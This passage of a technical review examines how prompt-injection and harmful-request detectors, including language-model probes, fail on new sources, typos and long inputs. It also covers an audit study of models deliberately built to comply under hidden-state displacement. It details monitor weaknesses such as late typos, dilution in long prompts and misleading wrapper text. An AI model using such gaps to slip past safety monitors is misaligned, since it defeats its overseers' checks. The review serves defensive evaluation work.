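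Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, supports the same explanation. Its public training sources had no exact overlap with the attacks in either benchmark, but they contained injections in documents and tool outputs. Liu could examine the training data of only these two detectors, so there is much less evidence for the training-format explanation than for the finding that a detector's ranking can depend strongly on the test source.

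False-positive rates were more consistent than detection rates. Detectors ranked fairly similarly by false positives on AgentDojo and τ-bench, with a correlation of 0.67, but their false-positive rates on ordinary text did not predict this ranking. Protect AI's detector flagged 1.2% of e-mails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of those from τ-bench.

### Limits of the test

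A leave-one-dataset-out result depends on which datasets the evaluator includes. If two datasets have similar origins, holding out one leaves much of its style in the training data, and the test underestimates the problem. Fomin points out that if the datasets are unlike the prompts in actual use, the test could underestimate or overestimate it.

Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, had exact duplicates in another dataset. The leave-one-dataset-out test does not eliminate leakage from these duplicates, contrary to what he writes, because when one dataset is held out, the copies in other datasets stay in the training data. But he is probably right that removing the duplicates would widen the gap, since held-out results on benign prompts would get worse.

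Average results are also less certain than 105,000 prompts might suggest, because the prompts come from only 17 datasets, and each dataset is one example of a new source. If the 29 datasets in *Latent Undertow* were a random sample of possible sources, a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across datasets would give the average accuracy a standard error of about five points. With 17 datasets and the same variation, it would be six or seven points. Comparing two classifiers on the same datasets is more precise, but most of the remedies changed the average by less than one point, which is still weak evidence of their effect on a new source.

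Finally, the test does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the classifier.

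## Measuring the representation directly: distances, overlap and interventions

Tests on new sources expose a fragile representation only if the evaluator has suitable prompts. Evaluators can also measure the representations directly. Mashaido and Das did this for three BERT-family text encoders and concluded that near-perfect detection can hide a "performance–robustness gap".

The dataset contains 10,000 generated prompts for each of four classes. Clean prompts are ordinary sentences built from templates. Prefix and suffix prompts add all or part of an instruction before or after such a sentence, and disguised prompts contain character-level changes. Three encoders trained to classify the prompts, DistilBERT, BERT-Base and BERT-Medium, reached accuracies of 0.993, 0.994 and 0.993. The same generator produced all the prompts, so this was an in-distribution test.

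Mashaido and Das then compared the final-layer vectors using the minimum distance between clean and disguised prompts, the mean distance between classes, and the within-class spread (the average distance between two prompts of the same class). Their formula for the spread squares the distances, but their reported figures are not squared. They report distances only for DistilBERT. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for each pair of classes.

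| | Clean | Suffix | Prefix | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.71 ± 0.84 | 25.65 ± 0.23 | 25.79 ± 0.17 | 24.34 ± 4.51 |
| Suffix | | 1.21 ± 0.40 | 23.93 ± 0.18 | 25.05 ± 0.18 |
| Prefix | | | 1.51 ± 0.60 | 25.15 ± 0.19 |
| Disguised | | | | 3.33 ± 6.23 |

The minimum distance between clean and disguised prompts was 1.02, less than the average distance between two clean prompts. Mashaido and Das conclude that some disguised prompts lie among the clean ones even though the classifier labels them correctly. They call this "latent embedding collapse" and interpret the large spread of the disguised prompts as severe instability.

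### Hidden overlap or ordinary errors

A simpler explanation for the same figures is that some of the disguised prompts lie in the clean cluster and the rest form their own cluster. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, can test this. If q is the share in the clean cluster and D is the distance between the two clusters, a clean and a disguised prompt are about 1.71 apart with probability q, and D apart otherwise. The mean distance is then 1.71q + D(1 − q), and the standard deviation is about (D − 1.71)√(q(1 − q)). Setting these equal to 24.34 and 4.51 gives q = 3.8% and D = 25.2, which is similar to the other distances between classes.

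This mixture also accounts for the spread of the disguised class. Two random disguised prompts would fall in different clusters with probability 2q(1 − q), or about 7.3%. To match the reported mean distance of 3.33, prompts within the main disguised cluster would have to average about 1.6 apart, much like prompts in the other classes. The standard deviation of the distances should then be about 6.2, close to the reported 6.23. Because the calculation did not use the reported standard deviation, the agreement is evidence for the mixture, although other arrangements could produce similar figures. If the mixture is right, about 96% of the disguised prompts are as tightly clustered as any other class, and the apparent instability comes from the remaining 4%.

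Many of those 4% may be misclassified. DistilBERT's error rate was 0.7% over four equal classes, so up to 2.8% of one class could be wrong if all the errors fell in it. The distances suggest that the errors are concentrated in the disguised class. Distances from prefix and suffix prompts to other classes vary so little that at most about 0.01% of these prompts can lie in the wrong cluster. Similarly, at most about 0.06% of clean prompts can lie in the disguised cluster. If the labels follow the clusters, nearly all the errors must be disguised prompts labelled clean.

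About three-quarters of the supposedly hidden overlap would then appear in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the classifier assigns each label to inputs of each true class. The remaining quarter, about 1% of the disguised prompts, is too small to interpret given such a rough calculation.

The calculation assumes that the distances and the accuracy come from the same prompts, and that the classifier computes its label from the vectors that Mashaido and Das measured. They don't say whether either assumption holds. If they averaged the vectors of all the tokens, for example, while the classifier used only one token's vector, a disguised prompt could lie among clean ones and still be labelled correctly. They also don't report distances for correctly classified prompts alone, which would settle the question. If the overlap disappeared among these prompts, it would have consisted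 of ordinary errors, and if it remained, their conclusion would be much stronger.

Some of the disguised prompts may also have had little or no disguise, because Mashaido and Das applied the changes at random. They do not give the probabilities, but if there were three independent changes, each made two-thirds of the time, one prompt in 27 (3.7%) would be left unchanged. Such a prompt would be a clean prompt with the wrong label, so the encoder should place it among the clean ones. But the minimum distance is some evidence against completely unaltered prompts. If hundreds of them were scattered through the clean cluster, there would probably be a pair closer than 1.02. Lightly altered prompts near the edge of that cluster would fit the minimum distance better.

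Mashaido and Das also claim that larger encoders have the same problem. Their only geometric evidence for BERT-Base and BERT-Medium is a set of two-dimensional plots, so readers cannot check this claim against measured distances.

### Better measures of distance and overlap

Even with reliable labels, a minimum over pairs is a weak statistic. Adding prompts can lower it but never raise it, so a larger test set can make the same classifier look worse. Two classes of 10,000 prompts each form 100 million pairs, so an accident that affects one pair in ten million would occur ten times on average.

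One bad example can also determine the result. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the minimum distance between images of different classes. In SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, one image appeared twice with different labels, which made the minimum zero, and another was very noisy. After they excluded these three of the 73,257 training examples, the minimum was 0.094. To interpret this distance, they could compare it with 0.031, the most that standard robustness tests on SVHN change an image, measured in the same way. There is no such reference point for the value of 1.02 for DistilBERT.

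Even a well-measured minimum distance between classes may be a poor guide to how much noise to add during training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) compared the amount suggested by this minimum with the amount that gave the best overall accuracy. The best amount was about twice the suggested one on simple two-dimensional data, but less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset.

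A more reliable alternative is the share of examples that must be removed before the classes separate. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) defines separateness as one minus this share. In the mixture above, removing 3.8% of the disguised prompts, which is 1.9% of the clean and disguised prompts together, would leave two well-separated clusters. A separateness of about 98% is more informative than a minimum of 1.02 because it shows what share of the prompts cause the problem.

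Raw distances, like raw margins, depend on the scale of the network's vectors. The silhouette score removes this dependence. For each prompt, let a be the average distance to the other prompts in its class, and b the average distance to the prompts in the nearest other class. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1. In the mixture, most disguised prompts would score about 0.9, and the stray ones about −0.9. The average would still be high, at 0.83, so an evaluator needs the distribution of scores as well as their average.

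Unlike these measures, the margin takes account of where the classifier's boundary lies. With more than two classes, it is the distance to the nearest boundary between the predicted class and another. An evaluator can report the 1st, 5th and 50th percentiles of the margin among correct predictions. With 10,000 prompts, one outlier can hardly affect the 1st percentile, since 100 prompts lie below it. Dividing the low percentiles by the median makes networks with different scales easier to compare.

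An input can have a small margin and still keep its label under small edits. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) tested how closely ranking images by their margins near the output matches ranking them by the smallest change that would alter their label. In most of the robustly trained image classifiers it examined, the two rankings were strongly correlated, with a Kendall correlation of up to 0.86. In two classifiers the correlation was much weaker, and small margins were a poor way to find vulnerable images. For a text classifier, small margins in a group of prompts are therefore a reason to test edits to those prompts, but not a measure of their fragility.

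Nearest neighbours provide a more direct check for overlap. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes a sample as misaligned if it is closer to a sample from another class than to its own class. An evaluator could take each correctly classified disguised prompt, find its ten nearest neighbours and count how many are clean. A noticeable share of these prompts would have mostly clean neighbours if Mashaido and Das are right, but almost none would if the overlap consists of ordinary errors. The result does not depend on the scale of the vectors, but the classes should be equal in size, since a larger class supplies more neighbours by chance. The evaluator should also leave out near-copies from the same template, because they can make a class look more coherent than it is.

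In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measured the geometry of image classifiers' representations on familiar data. Two of their measures predicted performance on new data more reliably than accuracy on the familiar data did. One was effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the examples of a class vary. Lower values predicted worse performance on new data. This is a reason for caution about treating a compact class as a sign of robustness, as Mashaido and Das do, although compactness and dimensionality are different properties. A similar study of prompt classifiers would be needed to show whether the same measures work for them.

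### Two-dimensional plots

Mashaido and Das support their numerical results with two-dimensional plots of the vectors, made using principal component analysis (PCA) and t-SNE. They see partial overlap between disguised and clean prompts in both.

PCA plots show only the two directions in which the vectors vary most, so differences in all other directions are lost. In DistilBERT, the centres of the four classes are all roughly 25 units apart and so form a nearly regular tetrahedron. A flat plot cannot preserve all of these distances. Two corners of a tetrahedron coincide when it is viewed along the edge joining them, so two well-separated classes could overlap in the plot. The overlap in these plots may still be real, since the distances also suggest that some disguised prompts lie near the clean ones, but the plots don't show how many do or whether the classifier labels them correctly.

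The other method, t-SNE, is designed to keep each point's neighbours close to it on the page. For each vector, it converts the distances to all the others into probabilities of being neighbours, then adjusts the plotted points until their neighbour probabilities are similar. It works well when the data have distinct clusters, but a clustered plot doesn't establish that the data are clustered. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that data with strong clusters and data with almost none can produce exactly the same plots.

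Adding a constant to every squared distance has no effect on t-SNE. For example, suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 10 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 9,900 gives 9,901 and 10,000, which correspond to distances of about 99.5 and 100. Points in different clusters are now barely farther apart than points in the same cluster, but t-SNE produces the same plot.

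t-SNE can also misplace outliers. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom had committed fraud and had unusual data. PCA separated most of the fraudulent users from the others, but t-SNE mixed them together. A disguised prompt that is far from every cluster could likewise appear inside the clean one. In another experiment, they generated 400 points in two clusters and added one point at the overall mean. This point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, though PCA still showed them. Such plots can suggest which prompts to examine, but claims about overlap need measurements on the original vectors.

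### Intervention tests and the audit gap

Distances describe the vectors that a network computes for the prompts in a test set. They do not show what the later layers would do if a vector were slightly different. To check this directly with an intervention test, the tester changes the hidden state while the network processes a prompt, runs the remaining layers, and compares the outcome with the normal one.

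Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, used such tests to study whether a language model that refuses harmful requests is robustly safe. Their "audit gap" is the difference between the safety an auditor can certify by observation and the weakness an intervention reveals. To prove that this gap can exist, they modified three small open models with safety training so that each still refused harmful requests in normal use but complied when a small displacement was added to its hidden states at a middle layer.

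They compared each modified model with its original in two kinds of audit. The static audits only observed the models. In tests of ordinary behaviour, the modified models complied with at most 5% of direct harmful requests, no more often than their originals. On a small set of jailbreak prompts, one modified model did clearly worse than its original and another did slightly better. A probe trained to separate the original model's refusals from compliant answers had an AUC of about 1.0 on both versions.

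The intervention audits displaced the hidden states by a limited amount. With displacements that the researchers optimised for each prompt, the modified models complied with 54% to 86% of harmful requests, compared with 3% to 48% for the originals. Random displacements of the same size caused compliance in at most 12% of cases. This control is necessary because almost any network will fail if its hidden states move far enough. The comparison with the originals is just as necessary, because an unmodified model reached 48%, so a rate that high does not prove a hidden defect.

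The probe's perfect score is not very surprising, because the probe had learned to tell a refusal from a compliant answer and both versions of each model refused in much the same way. It was not trained to detect how easily a refusal could be turned into compliance. Jiang and colleagues conclude that an audit must intervene on the model, but their measurements suggest that observation could sometimes be enough. At the last token of the prompt, which the probe did not read, the modified models' middle-layer states were already very close to those of an openly harmful model. An auditor who looked there could have noticed the difference without intervening. However, the direction that revealed the difference came from comparing the original model with a harmful version of it, which an ordinary auditor would not have.

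The modified models show that an audit gap is possible, but they don't show how common it is. Jiang and colleagues also tested four released models with safety training. Targeted displacement caused significantly more compliance than random displacement in only one of them, which complied with 16 of 60 requests under targeted displacement and 8 under random displacement.

### What carries over to input classifiers

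These experiments concern a model's own refusals, so the percentages do not apply to a separate classifier that labels prompts. The general point still applies, since classifiers A and B in the two-feature example gave the same benchmark labels but had different margins.

For a classifier with a linear last step, displacing the final vector provides no information beyond the margin, which the evaluator can calculate without an experiment. Interventions are more useful at earlier layers, where the effect of a displacement depends on all the computation that follows. The outcome to record there is whether the label changes between malicious and benign.

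The two comparisons used by Jiang and colleagues are still necessary: a random displacement of the same size, to test whether the direction matters, and a second classifier with similar accuracy, as a baseline. Displacements should also be scaled to the usual length of the hidden states at that layer, for the same reason that raw distances need scaling.

### Displacements that no prompt can produce

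The main objection to intervention tests is that users can change only the text of a prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove a version of this objection for steering, which adds a fixed vector to a language model's hidden states, in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026). A model accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many possible prompts, and the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Under common assumptions about how the model was trained, adding a steering vector to one of these points will almost surely not produce another. Even if someone chooses the vector so that the steered state matches a prompt's state at one token, the two will almost surely differ at the next. Mishra and colleagues therefore warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could have the same effect.

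The proof rules out exact matches, but a classifier can make the same mistake without one. Suppose a displaced final vector lies 2 units from the boundary, on the wrong side. Any real prompt whose vector lies within 2 units of it will receive the same wrong label. The proof does not establish whether such a prompt exists. Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that reproduced the steered states in three language models, and even the closest prompts they found produced states far from the steered ones. However, their two search methods could cover only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

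A displacement can also produce the expected outcome for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions easily create unnatural states. If all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, for example, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They call such a departure harmless if it does not affect the later layers, just as movement at right angles to a linear classifier's weights does not affect its output. They call it "pernicious" if it activates pathways that natural inputs never use, because the outcome then reveals little about how the network normally works. A departure that is harmless for one claim may be pernicious for another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*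 (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so a method for telling them apart cannot be checked against known answers.

These objections limit what an intervention can prove, but it can still suggest where to look for weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues also tested one of the three modified models with an automated search that could change only the text of the prompt. The search succeeded on 52% of 25 harmful requests, compared with 16% for the original model. The modified model's internal weakness was therefore accompanied by greater vulnerability to changes in the prompt text, but one deliberately modified model is weak evidence that the two are generally linked.

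An evaluator can use the same sequence on an input classifier. If displacing hidden states in a certain direction changes many labels, the evaluator can search a large collection of real prompts for those whose hidden states lie furthest in that direction and check whether their labels are wrong. The search is more likely to succeed if the displacement is derived from real text. For example, the evaluator could calculate the average displacement between malicious prompts and versions that people have reworded without changing the intent, then apply it to other malicious prompts. If their labels change, the evaluator could reword those prompts in the same way to test whether the weakness exists in actual text.

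## Typos, long inputs and the position at which a probe reads

Typos are a simple example of a change to the text that doesn't change its intent. *Latent Undertow*, by David, Fomin and LeVi, cites an earlier estimate that over 40% of the inputs people send to language models contain typos or grammatical errors. The models usually handle these errors well. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of "Crance", it replied that they probably meant France and that the capital was Paris. A probe on the same model can be more sensitive to typos, because it often reads the hidden state of a single token.

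A probe usually reads the hidden state at the last token of the user's message. In these language models, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the tenth token contains nothing about the eleventh. As *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) points out, a representation of the whole request can exist only from its last token onward. A probe at the last token therefore has access to the whole request in principle, but in practice the hidden state there depends most strongly on that token and the few before it. An error in the last words of a prompt therefore affects the probe more than the same error at the beginning.

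### How far a typo moves the hidden state

David, Fomin and LeVi measured this effect on prompts of 100 to 300 words. They replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard and compared the hidden states before and after at four layers in each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. They used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so every token had a counterpart in the original prompt. At the misspelled token, the hidden state rotated by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer, but its length hardly changed.

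If two vectors x and x′ both have length R and the angle between them is θ, the law of cosines gives ‖x′ − x‖² = 2R²(1 − cos θ). The distance between them is therefore

‖x′ − x‖ = 2R·sin(θ/2).

A 50-degree rotation is a movement of about 0.85R. Only the part of this movement along w changes a linear probe's score, so the angle limits how much a typo can change the score but does not determine the actual change.

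The rotation caused by a typo fades quickly along the prompt. About ten tokens later, it was below 15% of its value at the typo. One likely reason is that each later token starts from its own unchanged vector and draws on many tokens besides the misspelled one.

The model may also repair the error. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) found neurons that respond more strongly to misspelled text than to clean text. Many of these neurons are in the middle layers and seem to use the wider context to identify the intended word. When the researchers switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most in the smallest Gemma 2 model, its accuracy at naming words from misspelled definitions fell from 86% to 73%. Accuracy on correctly spelled definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than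 repair typos. In the models that David, Fomin and LeVi studied, any such repair does not seem to restore the vector at the misspelled token, since its rotation did not consistently decrease from layer to layer.

### Comparing angles at the same position

*Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a blog post from the authors' employer, Zenity Labs, compares the rotation at the typo with the angle between two unrelated prompts, about 34.6 degrees. It concludes that a typo moves a prompt's representation by more than the gap between two prompts with different meanings.

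The two angles come from different positions. David, Fomin and LeVi measured the 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts at the final position, where the probe reads. A typo ten tokens earlier rotated the vector there by only 4.7 degrees, or 14% of that angle. The corresponding distances are 0.59R for unrelated prompts and 0.08R for the typo. At the misspelled token, a fair baseline would be the rotation from substituting another correctly spelled word, which the study does not report. There is a similar mistake in the paper's discussion, which gives 43 to 56 degrees as the effect of ordinary typing on the final position.

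However, errors closer to the end rotate the vector at the final position more. Changing a question mark to a full stop, one token before the probe's position, rotated it by 7.9 degrees. In the short question about "Crance", where the wrong letter was in the last word, the rotation was 44.2 degrees. A second short example, with several errors near the end, gave 31.6 degrees. The blog post's conclusion may therefore hold for some short prompts. But the study includes only a few such examples, and the angle between unrelated short prompts could differ from 34.6 degrees.

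### The loss of recall

David, Fomin and LeVi trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using clean prompts. They then added ordinary typing errors near the end of each test prompt, such as wrong letters, a misplaced capital and changed final punctuation, with an average of 3.3 edits per prompt. They present this as a stress test and do not claim that it matches how people type. They used cross-validation, so the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

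| | Clean prompts | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe missed 26 of every 1,000 malicious prompts before the errors and 146 afterwards. AUC fell by only 0.0055 because it averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and the loss of recall was already down to 2.8 points at a rate of 5%. A loss of 12 points at every rate would have reduced AUC by 0.12. If the loss shrank evenly between 1% and 5%, that range would account for about 0.003 of the fall in AUC. The remaining 0.0025 would correspond to an average loss of about a quarter of a point across all other rates.

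The changes in individual scores explain why the loss is so concentrated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score hardly changed for either class, but one malicious prompt in 20 fell by at least 0.49 and one benign prompt in 20 rose by at least 0.185. Most prompts kept nearly the same score and a minority moved a long way, which does not match Zenity Labs' description of the whole distribution sliding. However, where scores were very close to 0 or 1, the underlying values could have moved more before they were converted to probabilities.

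The researchers obtained the 85.4% figure after resetting the threshold to give 1% false positives on the misspelled benign prompts. An operator who kept the old threshold would probably lose less recall but get more than 1% false positives, because typos raised the scores of some benign prompts.

To check whether the language models still understood the misspelled prompts, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare 594 pairs of responses to clean and misspelled versions. It judged that the responding model had understood the same intent in 94.6% of pairs. When the errors were near the end of the prompt, the responses were equivalent in 82% to 96% of pairs, depending on the model and class of prompt.

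A more complex classifier at the same position did not help. A small neural network that read the same final vector lost 12.5 points of recall, about as much as the linear probe.

### Reading more tokens, or a later one

Pooling combines information from many tokens into one score. *Latent Undertow* compares four ways of doing this. One probe averages the vectors of the last 16 tokens before applying a linear classifier. Another applies a small neural network to every token of the message and averages the results. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. A maximum-pooling probe takes the highest token score for each of several learned features and adds up those scores.

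The researchers tried two other repairs on the original final-token probe. One was to train it on misspelled prompts, and the other was to move its reading position to the end of a short text added after the user's message. The table gives the change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. In the test with typos throughout, every second word contained an error.

| Probe | Typos near the end (points) | Typos throughout (points) |
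|---|---|---|
| Final token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Neural network on each token, then average | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum pooling | −0.5 | −3.9 |
| Final token, trained on typos | −3.7 | not tested |
| End of an added text | −0.6 | not tested |

Averaging works well when only a few vectors move. If k of n vectors each move by a distance c, their average moves by at most kc/n, or by √k·c/n if the movements are at right angles. One disturbed vector among 16 therefore moves the average by about 0.06c. Eight would move it by between 0.18c, if the movements are at right angles, and 0.5c, if they are all in the same direction.

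None of the pooled probes kept its full recall when typos occurred throughout the prompt, and the neural network that averages over tokens did much worse than the final-token probe. David, Fomin and LeVi attribute this to the uniform average, which cannot give misspelled tokens less weight. But the linear probe on the last 16 tokens also uses a uniform average, and it lost only 4.5 points. The cause could be the neural network, the much larger number of tokens, or both. Testing a linear probe that averages over the whole message would help distinguish these explanations.

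The final-token probe lost less recall when typos were spread throughout the prompt than when about three appeared near the end. This is consistent with the position of typos mattering, since the effect of an early typo has largely faded by the last token.

To train the probe on typos, the researchers added a random selection of errors near the end of each training prompt, so the training data included many combinations. Recall on clean prompts stayed at about 97.5%, and recall on misspelled prompts rose from 85.4% to 93.8%. The training and test errors were of similar kinds, so the probe may do worse on errors that were not in its training data.

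The largest improvement for a probe that reads one token came from adding an instruction of about 30 tokens after the user's message, to reflect on the message and answer carefully. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of this instruction. The serving software then discards the computations for the added text, so the text does not affect the reply. With this change and retraining, recall was 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on misspelled ones.

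The researchers attribute the result to distance, because the new reading position lies beyond the range in which a typo has much effect. Their measurements suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Putting the added text in a separate system message instead of the user's message roughly halved the typo's effect at the new position. The difference for a single typo was about 9 degrees, which implies that a rotation of roughly 9 degrees remained. A typo ten tokens from the original final position caused a smaller rotation there, 4.7 degrees, though the typos in the two experiments may have been at different distances from the end. The added text may therefore also help by increasing the margins or by changing the direction in which typos move the vector. The higher recall on clean prompts is consistent with larger margins.

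The extra processing time depends on how many requests the model handles at once and how long they are. The added text took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 milliseconds for 32 short requests together, a 35% increase over processing those 32 requests alone. With the longest prompts in the test, about 1,530 tokens each, the increase was 3%.

David and Fomin later found that the wording of the added text also affects accuracy on held-out datasets. A neutral request to read the message carefully lowered Llama's average AUC by 0.4 points, with improvements on some datasets and a fall from 83 to 63 on Mosscap. Asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average by 3.8 points. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6 points, so most of the benefit came from asking for a classification at all. The gain was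 similar for Gemma but small for Qwen. Added text also improved pooled probes in 110 of 120 combinations of probe, model layer and wording. David and Fomin rely on the earlier study for the resistance to typos and do not retest it with the new wordings.

### Typos in unfamiliar sources

Even without typos, recall at 1% false positives was much lower in the leave-one-dataset-out test, which uses prompts from a dataset excluded from the probe's training. The next table gives averages for the seven datasets in *Latent Undertow* that contain both classes.

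| Probe | Recall on clean prompts | Typos near the end (points) | Typos throughout (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | 38.9% | −3.5 | −5.3 |
| Average of last 16 tokens | 44.3% | −0.9 | −4.1 |
| Neural network on each token, then average | 40.6% | −1.5 | −5.1 |
| Attention | 46.3% | +1.4 | −2.5 |
| Maximum pooling | 44.3% | −1.0 | −6.2 |
| End of an added text | 47.2% | −4.5 | not tested |

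The final-token probe seems less sensitive to typos here largely because its recall was lower to begin with. On AgentDojo and BIPIA, it caught under 3% of attacks before any typos were added. On two datasets where it did well, SafeGuard and a collection of jailbreaks, typos near the end reduced recall by 8 and 11 points, almost as much as in cross-validation.

On unfamiliar sources, the added text improved recall but no longer protected it from typos. Typos lowered recall by 4.5 points with the text and 3.5 without it, or about 9% of the clean recall in each case. The probe with the added text still caught more attacks after typos, 42.7% compared with 35.4%. A developer should therefore not expect a new application to get the protection seen in cross-validation, where the added text removed 95% of the loss. Averages over seven very different datasets are also too uncertain to establish a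 small advantage for any one design.

The choice of pooling can greatly affect accuracy on benign datasets about software tools. On xLAM, the attention probe labelled 99.5% of prompts correctly, compared with 7.3% for the final-token probe and 0.2% for the mean-pooled neural network. On APIGen-MT, however, every probe labelled fewer than 3% correctly. The final-token probe caught all the injections in InjecAgent, but its false alarms on both benign tool datasets suggest that it may have responded partly to the tool format.

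These probe results come from one layer of one language model. The researchers used Qwen and Gemma only to measure rotations and compare responses. All three authors work for Zenity, and Zenity Labs writes that the single-position probe is the baseline the company deploys.

### Evidence at earlier tokens

Even without typos, the last token's hidden state may omit useful information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that each hidden state contains only a compressed and filtered version of the earlier context, so pooling across positions can recover information that no single position retains. An ordinary benchmark may not reveal this loss. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), reading the last token of Llama 8B gave an F1 of 86.3, compared with 84.1 for averaging over all tokens. The last token was also better for the other two models. *Monitoring the Internal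 Monologue* (2026) found that average and maximum scores stayed stable as a model's reasoning text grew, but the last-token score did not.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examined final-token probes on three language models. The probes caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside deliberately misleading text. Widening the probe's intermediate layer from 64 to 1,024 units did not reliably help. Recall on the misleading prompts rose by about six points for Llama, hardly changed for Mistral and fell by about eight points for OLMo 3.

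Doda then applied the same probe to every token of the missed prompts. The original request could be found word for word in 279 of the 696 misses. In all 279, the probe's score was high somewhere in the request but low at the prompt's last token. Doda concludes that the probe could detect evidence of harm earlier in the prompt, but that this evidence had disappeared by the end.

When Doda classified each prompt by the highest score anywhere in it, the probe flagged every harmless XSTest prompt as well as every misleading one. A high score somewhere in a passage therefore does not show that the probe detected harm there. To show that, Doda would have to compare the harmful passages with harmless passages of the same length in the same prompts.

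The probe may have raised false alarms partly because it was trained only on last tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a related result for several concepts and models. A direction calculated from last-token states always separated the classes less well when the researchers scored each text by its highest-scoring token. The paper does not test directions calculated from all tokens, so the result is evidence against reusing a last-token probe at other positions, but not against maximum pooling in general.

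Doda had more success using the order of the hidden states. This method fits one statistical model to the sequences of states in harmful prompts and another to those in benign prompts, then compares how likely a new sequence is under each. It caught 97% to 98% of the misleading prompts, including 89.8% to 94.5% of those that the final-token probe had missed. It flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 23% to 36% for the final-token probe. Doda did not test harmless requests inside the same misleading text, so the method might have detected the unusual surrounding text rather than the harmful request. Doda presents it as a diagnostic, not a finished detector.

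### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

The position problem becomes much larger when a prompt contains hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained them mainly on short prompts, but their tests also included long prompts that combined a request with a large amount of code. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

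A simple average fails on such prompts because irrelevant tokens vastly outnumber relevant ones. If 50 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt are relevant, they contribute one part in 18,000 to the average. An attention probe can give relevant tokens more weight, but the weights must add up to one. If each relevant token got 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 relevant tokens would have 94% of the total weight in a 500-token prompt but only 0.8% in a 900,000-token prompt.

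Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but any single token can then cause a false alarm. If each benign token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.05% for a 500-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues' main new probe design computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. An isolated high score has less effect than under pure maximum pooling, and distant text cannot dilute a relevant passage. They also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies a program and keeps the better versions. The search produced designs that also rely on maxima.

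| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Maximum-pooling probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.7% |
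| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

Nothing in the results on short attacks suggests that the first two probes fail on long ones. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the long benign prompts and missed most of the attacks, although they write that it flags too much on long inputs.

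The differences between the best designs are small. Nearly all the percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, which would mean that the windowed probe missed seven and AlphaEvolve's design missed eleven. The search that produced AlphaEvolve's design also used some long prompts to choose between candidates, so its result is not a pure test of transfer from short to long inputs.

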